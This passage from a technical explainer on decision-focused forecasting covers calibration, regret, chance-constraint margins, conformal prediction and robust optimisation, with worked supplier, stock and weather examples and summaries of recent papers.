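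average regret = E[C_R(x_Q) − C_R(x_R)] + E[C_R(x_R) − C_P(x_P)].

Both terms are nonnegative. The first is the loss from miscalibration, which is zero when Q equals R. A decision-maker can remove it by recording the outcome that follows each forecast and acting on R instead of Q. The second is the loss from missing detail, which only new information can reduce.

The table shows both losses for a seller who pays 9 for each missing unit and 1 for each surplus unit. The small discrepancies are due to rounding.

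| Forecast | Average cost | Loss from miscalibration | Loss from missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 10, every day | 44.8 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| Overall distribution, every day | 34.6 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Separate for each kind of day, means 10 too high | 32.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Separate for each kind of day, correct | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

The miscalibrated forecast in the third row leads to lower costs than the calibrated one in the second, so calibration alone isn't enough to rank two forecasts. Replacing the exact overall distribution with a Gaussian forecast that has the same mean and standard deviation would raise the cost by less than 0.01.

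Whether a loss counts as regret depends on what could have been known when the decision was made. If no evidence available in the morning distinguishes quiet days from busy ones, the 6.6 is part of the perfect-information gap, not regret.

### Reliability at one quantile or at the mean

This seller doesn't need full calibration. Suppose that, across all the days when the seller orders x units, demand is at most x with probability 90%. By the quantile rule, x is the best single order for those days, so the seller can't lower the cost by adjusting orders based only on their size. The rest of the forecast can be wrong, as it was in the earlier example with a mean of 112.8 and a standard deviation of 10.

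Orders of each size must cover demand on 90% of the days they are placed. If orders of 120 cover demand on 80% of days and orders of 130 cover it every day, the overall coverage may be 90%, but the seller should raise the smaller orders and cut the larger ones. Another seller, who pays only 3 for each missing unit, needs a reliable 75% quantile and may find the same forecast useless.

Some decisions depend only on means, as in linear programmes and problems with certainty equivalence. For these decisions, a forecast is reliable enough if, whenever it predicts a particular mean, the outcomes average to that value.

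### One safety margin for two regimes

Coarseness has a different effect on a chance constraint. Suppose a load differs from its predicted mean by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 in a calm regime and 3 in a volatile one, and that both regimes are equally likely. An operator who can't tell them apart needs one margin k that keeps the overall violation probability at 5%:

½[1 − Φ(k)] + ½[1 − Φ(k/3)] = 0.05.

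The solution is about 3.85. It is correct on average, but nearly all the violations happen in the volatile regime.

| Plan | Margin, calm | Margin, volatile | Average margin | Violations, calm | Violations, volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled margin | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0.006% | 10% |
| 5% in each regime | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 | 5% | 5% |
| Smallest average margin with 5% overall | 2.04 | 4.22 | 3.13 | 2% | 8% |

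Some unevenness in violations between regimes is efficient if the violation limit applies only on average. The last plan allows more violations in the volatile regime because preventing them requires a wider margin there. The pooled margin concentrates violations in that regime much more, and it also costs more than either alternative.

The unevenness hardly matters if the regime changes at random from day to day, every violation does the same harm, and the rules limit only the yearly total. It matters more when a regime lasts. Over ten volatile days with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is 65% with the pooled margin and 40% with separate margins that limit violations to 5% of days in each regime. It also matters if the regimes affect different people, or if large violations do more damage than small ones. The average overshoot across all days is about 70% larger with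 the pooled margin than with separate margins, although violations are equally frequent.

A forecaster who reports only the pooled mean and variance adds another error, because the mixture of regimes isn't Gaussian. For a 5% target, the pooled standard deviation of 2.24 gives a Gaussian margin of 3.68, but the true violation probability is 5.5%. For a 0.1% target, it is 0.53%, about five times the target.

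### Calibration tests tied to the decision

Full calibration is hard to check when a forecast covers many quantities. With ten quantities, each rounded to five levels, there are nearly ten million possible forecasts, and most would never occur twice. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, therefore study weaker conditions of the form

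E[h(f)(Y − f)] = 0 for every h in a chosen set,

where f is the predicted mean, Y is the outcome and each h is a test function. If the set contains all functions, this is full calibration of the mean. Decision calibration uses one test for each action. On all the occasions when the forecast makes that action look best, the average outcome must equal the average prediction.

Suppose supplier A always charges 10 and supplier B's price varies. There are four equally common kinds of day:

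| Predicted mean price of B | True mean price of B | Plug-in choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | B |
| 8 | 11 | B |
| 12 | 14 | A |
| 14 | 12 | A |

Every prediction is wrong, but the forecast passes both tests because the predicted and true prices both average 7 when the buyer chooses B and 13 when the buyer chooses A. On days with a prediction of 8, the buyer would save 1 by switching to A. A buyer who knows only that the forecast passes the tests can't tell this, because exact predictions would also pass, and the same switch would then cost 2.

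Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under decision calibration, the plug-in rule has the lowest worst-case average cost of all rules that use only the forecast. Their proof uses duality, but there is also a short proof for costs that are linear in the outcome. The plug-in rule's average cost depends only on the average outcome over the days assigned to each action, and the tests determine those averages. Its average cost is therefore the same, 8.5 here, in every world consistent with the tests. In one of those worlds the predictions are exact, so no rule can average less than 8.5 there, and every other rule has a worst case of at least 8.5.

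The result still holds if the forecast passes additional tests, so one forecast can serve several decision-makers if it passes the tests for each of them. Earlier work had shown only that, under decision calibration, a decision-maker cannot gain by always replacing one action with another, for example by choosing A whenever the forecast favours B.

When a forecast is not known to pass these tests, a cautious decision-maker should hedge. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best rule is to act on an adjusted forecast, the least favourable one that the known tests allow. If the forecaster is known to be right on average within certain ranges of predictions, the adjusted forecast is the average prediction in the range. If predictions of B's price between 8 and 12 average 9, the cautious buyer chooses B throughout that range, even when the prediction is 11. Ranges in which every prediction favours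 the same supplier need no adjustment. If the forecaster is known only to be unbiased overall, the cautious buyer ignores the daily predictions.

They tested hedging on two data sets with a neural network trained on squared error. Such training makes the errors roughly uncorrelated with the predictions, and this was the only test that the hedged rule relied on. One task was to choose a capacity level for a bicycle-sharing scheme, and the other an investment level based on Californian house prices. Higher payoffs are better:

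| Task | Conditions | Plug-in | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles | Worst case for plug-in | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case for plug-in | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Hedging lowered the payoff by 2% to 4% in ordinary conditions and raised it by 5% to 7% in the worst case. For hedging to break even, the worst case would have to apply about 37% of the time for bicycles and 45% for housing. These worst cases are artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often hedging would raise the payoff in practice. The theory also assumes finitely many actions and a decision-maker who cares only about the average payoff, so it gives no guarantee for a chance constraint.

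### Measuring miscalibration by the loss it can cause

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a user needs to know how much regret the remaining error could cause. For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. This average includes errors that don't affect the decision. In the route example, predicting a 10% chance of delay when the true chance is 20% causes no regret, because both are below the 25% threshold.

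*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a measure that Hu and Wu proposed in 2024. The measure is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by consistently swapping some actions for others. It is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the expected calibration error.

Hu and Wu's measure cannot be reliably estimated from a sample, however large. Suppose a perfect forecaster issues probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds, with no two equal. In hindsight, a user could choose a separate action for each forecast to suit its outcome, so the sample measure would always be at least 1/9, although the true value is zero.

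Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by having users round the probability before acting on it. Their measure randomly rounds each forecast up or down to a multiple of 1/m, groups forecasts that round to the same value, and finds how often the event occurred in each group. For each decision threshold, it adds up how far these frequencies fall on the wrong side of the threshold, weighting by group size and allowing for rounding. It takes the largest total across thresholds and chooses m so that this loss and the rounding error 1/m are similar in size.

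Someone who acts on the rounded forecasts can gain at most four times the measure by swapping actions. A value of 0.01 therefore limits the avoidable loss to 40 in a decision whose payoffs range over 1,000. The table compares how quickly the error in estimating each measure from T past forecasts shrinks for a calibrated forecaster, leaving out constants:

| Measure | Swaps covered | Estimation error |
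|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wu's measure | All | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only swaps that preserve the order of the forecasts | T^(−1/2) |
| Calibration error after rounding | All | T^(−1/3) |
| The new measure | All | T^(−1/2), times a logarithm |

Reducing the estimation error tenfold takes roughly 100 times as much data with the new measure and 1,000 times as much with the older rounded one. The new measure applies only to yes-or-no events, such as whether a power line overloads. It also does not penalise a lack of detail, so a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency gets a perfect score.

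### Forecast skill and decision costs in weather forecasting

A forecast with a better statistical score can lead to worse decisions. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with Arches, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model produced 50 scenarios per forecast for 2021, up to 15 days ahead.

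The main statistical score was the continuous ranked probability score, which is proportional to the stock-ordering cost averaged over all quantiles. The two models had similar scores for temperature. But a model can have a good average score while doing badly at some quantiles, and a particular decision may depend on only one quantile.

In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die below a certain temperature. Raeth and Ludwig varied this threshold from −4°C to 4°C, along with the relative costs of lost crops and unnecessary protection. At 15 days ahead, choosing Arches lowered the grower's costs by up to 15% at low thresholds and raised them by up to 11% at high ones. In a similar heat-protection task, choosing Arches 10 days ahead lowered costs by up to 9% at high thresholds.

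The third task was to promise a level of wind power, with penalties for delivering less. The differences in cost were small. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the task, like the statistical score, uses the whole range of wind speeds.

Raeth and Ludwig also report a "cost gap", the absolute difference between predicted and actual cost, and call a small gap decision calibration. This is a different condition from the one Kiyani and colleagues use. Raeth and Ludwig calculate the gap for each forecast before averaging, which can favour overconfident forecasts. In the route example, a traveller with the correct odds expects route B to take 24 minutes, but the trip takes either 20 or 60, so the average gap is 7.2 minutes. A traveller who wrongly rules out any delay has an average gap of only 4 minutes. The actual costs are therefore better evidence than the gap.

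The "up to" figures are the extremes over many hypothetical tasks in a single year. Raeth and Ludwig also compared each model with a different record of observed weather, which could account for part of the differences. The results still show that a user should test a forecast on the intended decision before choosing it for its statistical score.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Some forecasters supply a set that contains the outcome with a stated probability. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost over the set. If the set has 95% coverage, the actual cost is at or below this worst-case cost at least 95% of the time.

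Simeone proves that the right set of outcomes can be as useful as the whole distribution to someone who wants the lowest cost limit that holds with 95% probability. But finding that set requires the distribution and the costs. An arbitrary 95% set still gives a valid limit, but may lead to an unnecessarily expensive decision.

Conformal prediction constructs such sets from past errors without assuming a family of distributions. For example, 99 past errors that were not used to fit the forecast can set a limit for the next error. If all 100 errors are equally likely to occur in any order, the next one has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding the 95th smallest of the 99. This coverage is an average over all situations, so with plenty of data from the calm and volatile regimes, a one-sided version of the method would give the pooled margin of 3.85.

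The size of the set limits the cost of this caution. Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, restate an earlier result for costs that are L-Lipschitz in the outcome. If the set contains the outcome, then

worst cost of the robust decision − lowest cost in hindsight ≤ L × diameter of the set.

This is because the cost of the best decision in hindsight rises by at most L times the set's diameter when the outcome moves from its actual value to any other point in the set. The robust decision's worst cost over the set is no higher than the hindsight decision's worst cost.

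The bound can be very loose. For the original stock problem with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a central 95% set runs from 60.8 to 139.2. With L = 9, the bound is 706. The robust order is 131.4, which never costs more than 70.6 within the set and has a regret of about 1.3.

Patel and Tewari extend the result to forecasts of entire functions, such as a temperature field. Past data record such functions only at limited resolution, so Patel and Tewari enlarge the set to allow for finer variation. They enlarge it less as the resolution improves.

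### Calibrating the loss directly

Large forecast errors can be harmless in a linear programme, so an uncertainty set based on the size of the errors is often much too cautious. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) instead applies conformal prediction to the loss relative to the best decision in hindsight. It uses a known upper bound on that loss, because a set defined by the exact loss would not limit the worst-case loss of any alternative decision.

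Let η be the limit that the method finds for this upper bound at a 90% confidence level, and let Γ be the predicted lead of the best corner over the next best. With probability at least 90%, the plug-in decision loses no more than

max(η − 2Γ, 0).

Suppose the predicted costs of three suppliers are 11, 14 and 15, so Γ is 3. If η is 5, the limit is zero and the buyer has no reason to look for a safer choice. In small tests on choosing items under a capacity constraint, the limit was zero in about 31% of cases.

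The 90% is an average over all cases, so the cases with a limit of zero could fail more often than the rest. If all the permitted failures were among them, almost a third of these apparently safe decisions would be wrong. A user who plans to rely on these decisions should check their failure rate separately.

In larger tests, Zhao and colleagues also looked for decisions with a lower worst-case loss:

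| Decision | Average loss | Average loss in worst 5% of cases | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 7.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Robust, corners only | 7.8 | 61.8 | 10% |
| Robust, any mixture | 11.1 | 52.6 | 99% |

Allowing mixtures reduced the worst losses by 13% but raised the average loss by 46%. The version restricted to corners was slightly worse than the plug-in decision on both measures. On these results, the plain forecast is the better choice for someone who cares about the average loss.

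### Forecasts with no reliable error bound

Conformal prediction needs past cases that resemble the next one. Without them, the decision-maker may not know even roughly how large the error could be. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) proposes a way to choose a decision that performs reasonably well at every error size. For errors of at most γ, it measures how far the decision's worst cost exceeds the lowest worst cost that someone who knew γ could achieve. It chooses the decision that keeps this excess as small as possible across all values of γ, either in absolute terms or relative to a chosen function of γ.

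Suppose supplier A charges 10 and the forecast for supplier B is 8. B's price could exceed the forecast by up to γ, and the buyer knows only that γ is between 0 and 6. Taking a share s from B has a worst cost of 10 − 2s + γs. The excess over the lowest worst cost achievable if γ were known is 2(1 − s) when γ = 0 and 4s when γ = 6. Only these two extreme values matter here because the worst cost rises linearly with γ. The two excesses are equal at s = 1/3, so a buyer who takes a third from B never has an excess above 1.33. Taking everything from B could give an excess of 4, and taking nothing could give 2.

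Minimising worst-case regret can be risky, because it also counts missing a low price as a loss. If B's price could be anything from 2 to 14, this method buys two thirds from B. In Kurtz and van Parys's example of choosing a depot site, it has a higher worst-case cost than the plug-in decision at every error size.

They also tested their method on a purchasing problem with 50 items. Ordinary robust optimisation gave its best balance of average and worst costs when the assumed set of outcomes was too small to contain any of the actual ones, so its formal guarantee applied to none of them. With Gaussian data, the new method gave a better balance for most of its settings. It doesn't ensure a small excess, however. If no decision does well at every error size, the calculated excess is large, and the user can see that a better forecast would be valuable.

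### When missing detail costs little

The buyer loses nothing from a coarse forecast if the best decision is the same in every situation that it lumps together. Suppose dry and wet days are equally likely, supplier A costs 10, and supplier B costs 11 on dry days and 13 on wet days. A is always cheaper, so knowing the weather wouldn't help the buyer. If B instead costs 8 on dry days and 16 on wet days, knowing the weather would save 1 a day on average. B's average cost is 12 in both cases, so the buyer can't distinguish them from the coarse forecast alone. The buyer also needs a limit on how far the means vary, to compare with the smallest change in the means that would alter the decision. The decision-stability margin is used in a similar way for individual outcomes.

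In a smooth problem, the best decision usually varies between situations, but a flat cost keeps the loss small. The loss from missing detail is about half the curvature times the variance of the best decision across situations. For Gaussian demand whose mean varies but whose standard deviation σ does not, this gives

loss / optimal cost ≈ ½ × (spread of the best orders / σ)²,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the best orders. If the quiet and busy days had means of 98 and 102, separate forecasts would save only about 0.8%. With means of 88 and 112, the formula gives 28% and the exact figure is 23%. To keep the loss below 1%, the spread must be less than about a seventh of σ. A full model of the distribution can be similarly unimportant, as in the airline case where it could add at most 1% to profit.

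A coarse forecast must still be reliable at the quantile or mean that the decision uses. A seller can check this from past orders without examining the whole distribution. Out of 500 orders placed at the predicted 90% quantile, about 50 should run short. A count between 37 and 63 is consistent with chance, while a count of 80 is strong evidence that the orders are too low. The seller should also check small and large orders separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

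A coarse forecast can be enough to satisfy a chance constraint that applies only on average, but a more detailed one may still save money. Knowing the regime in advance would let the operator cut the average margin from 3.85 to 3.13, saving about 7 a day at a shadow price of 10 per unit of margin. If the 5% limit applies within each regime, an operator who can't tell the regimes apart must always keep the margin of 4.93 that the volatile regime requires. Knowing the regime would then lower the average margin to 3.29 and save about 16 a day.
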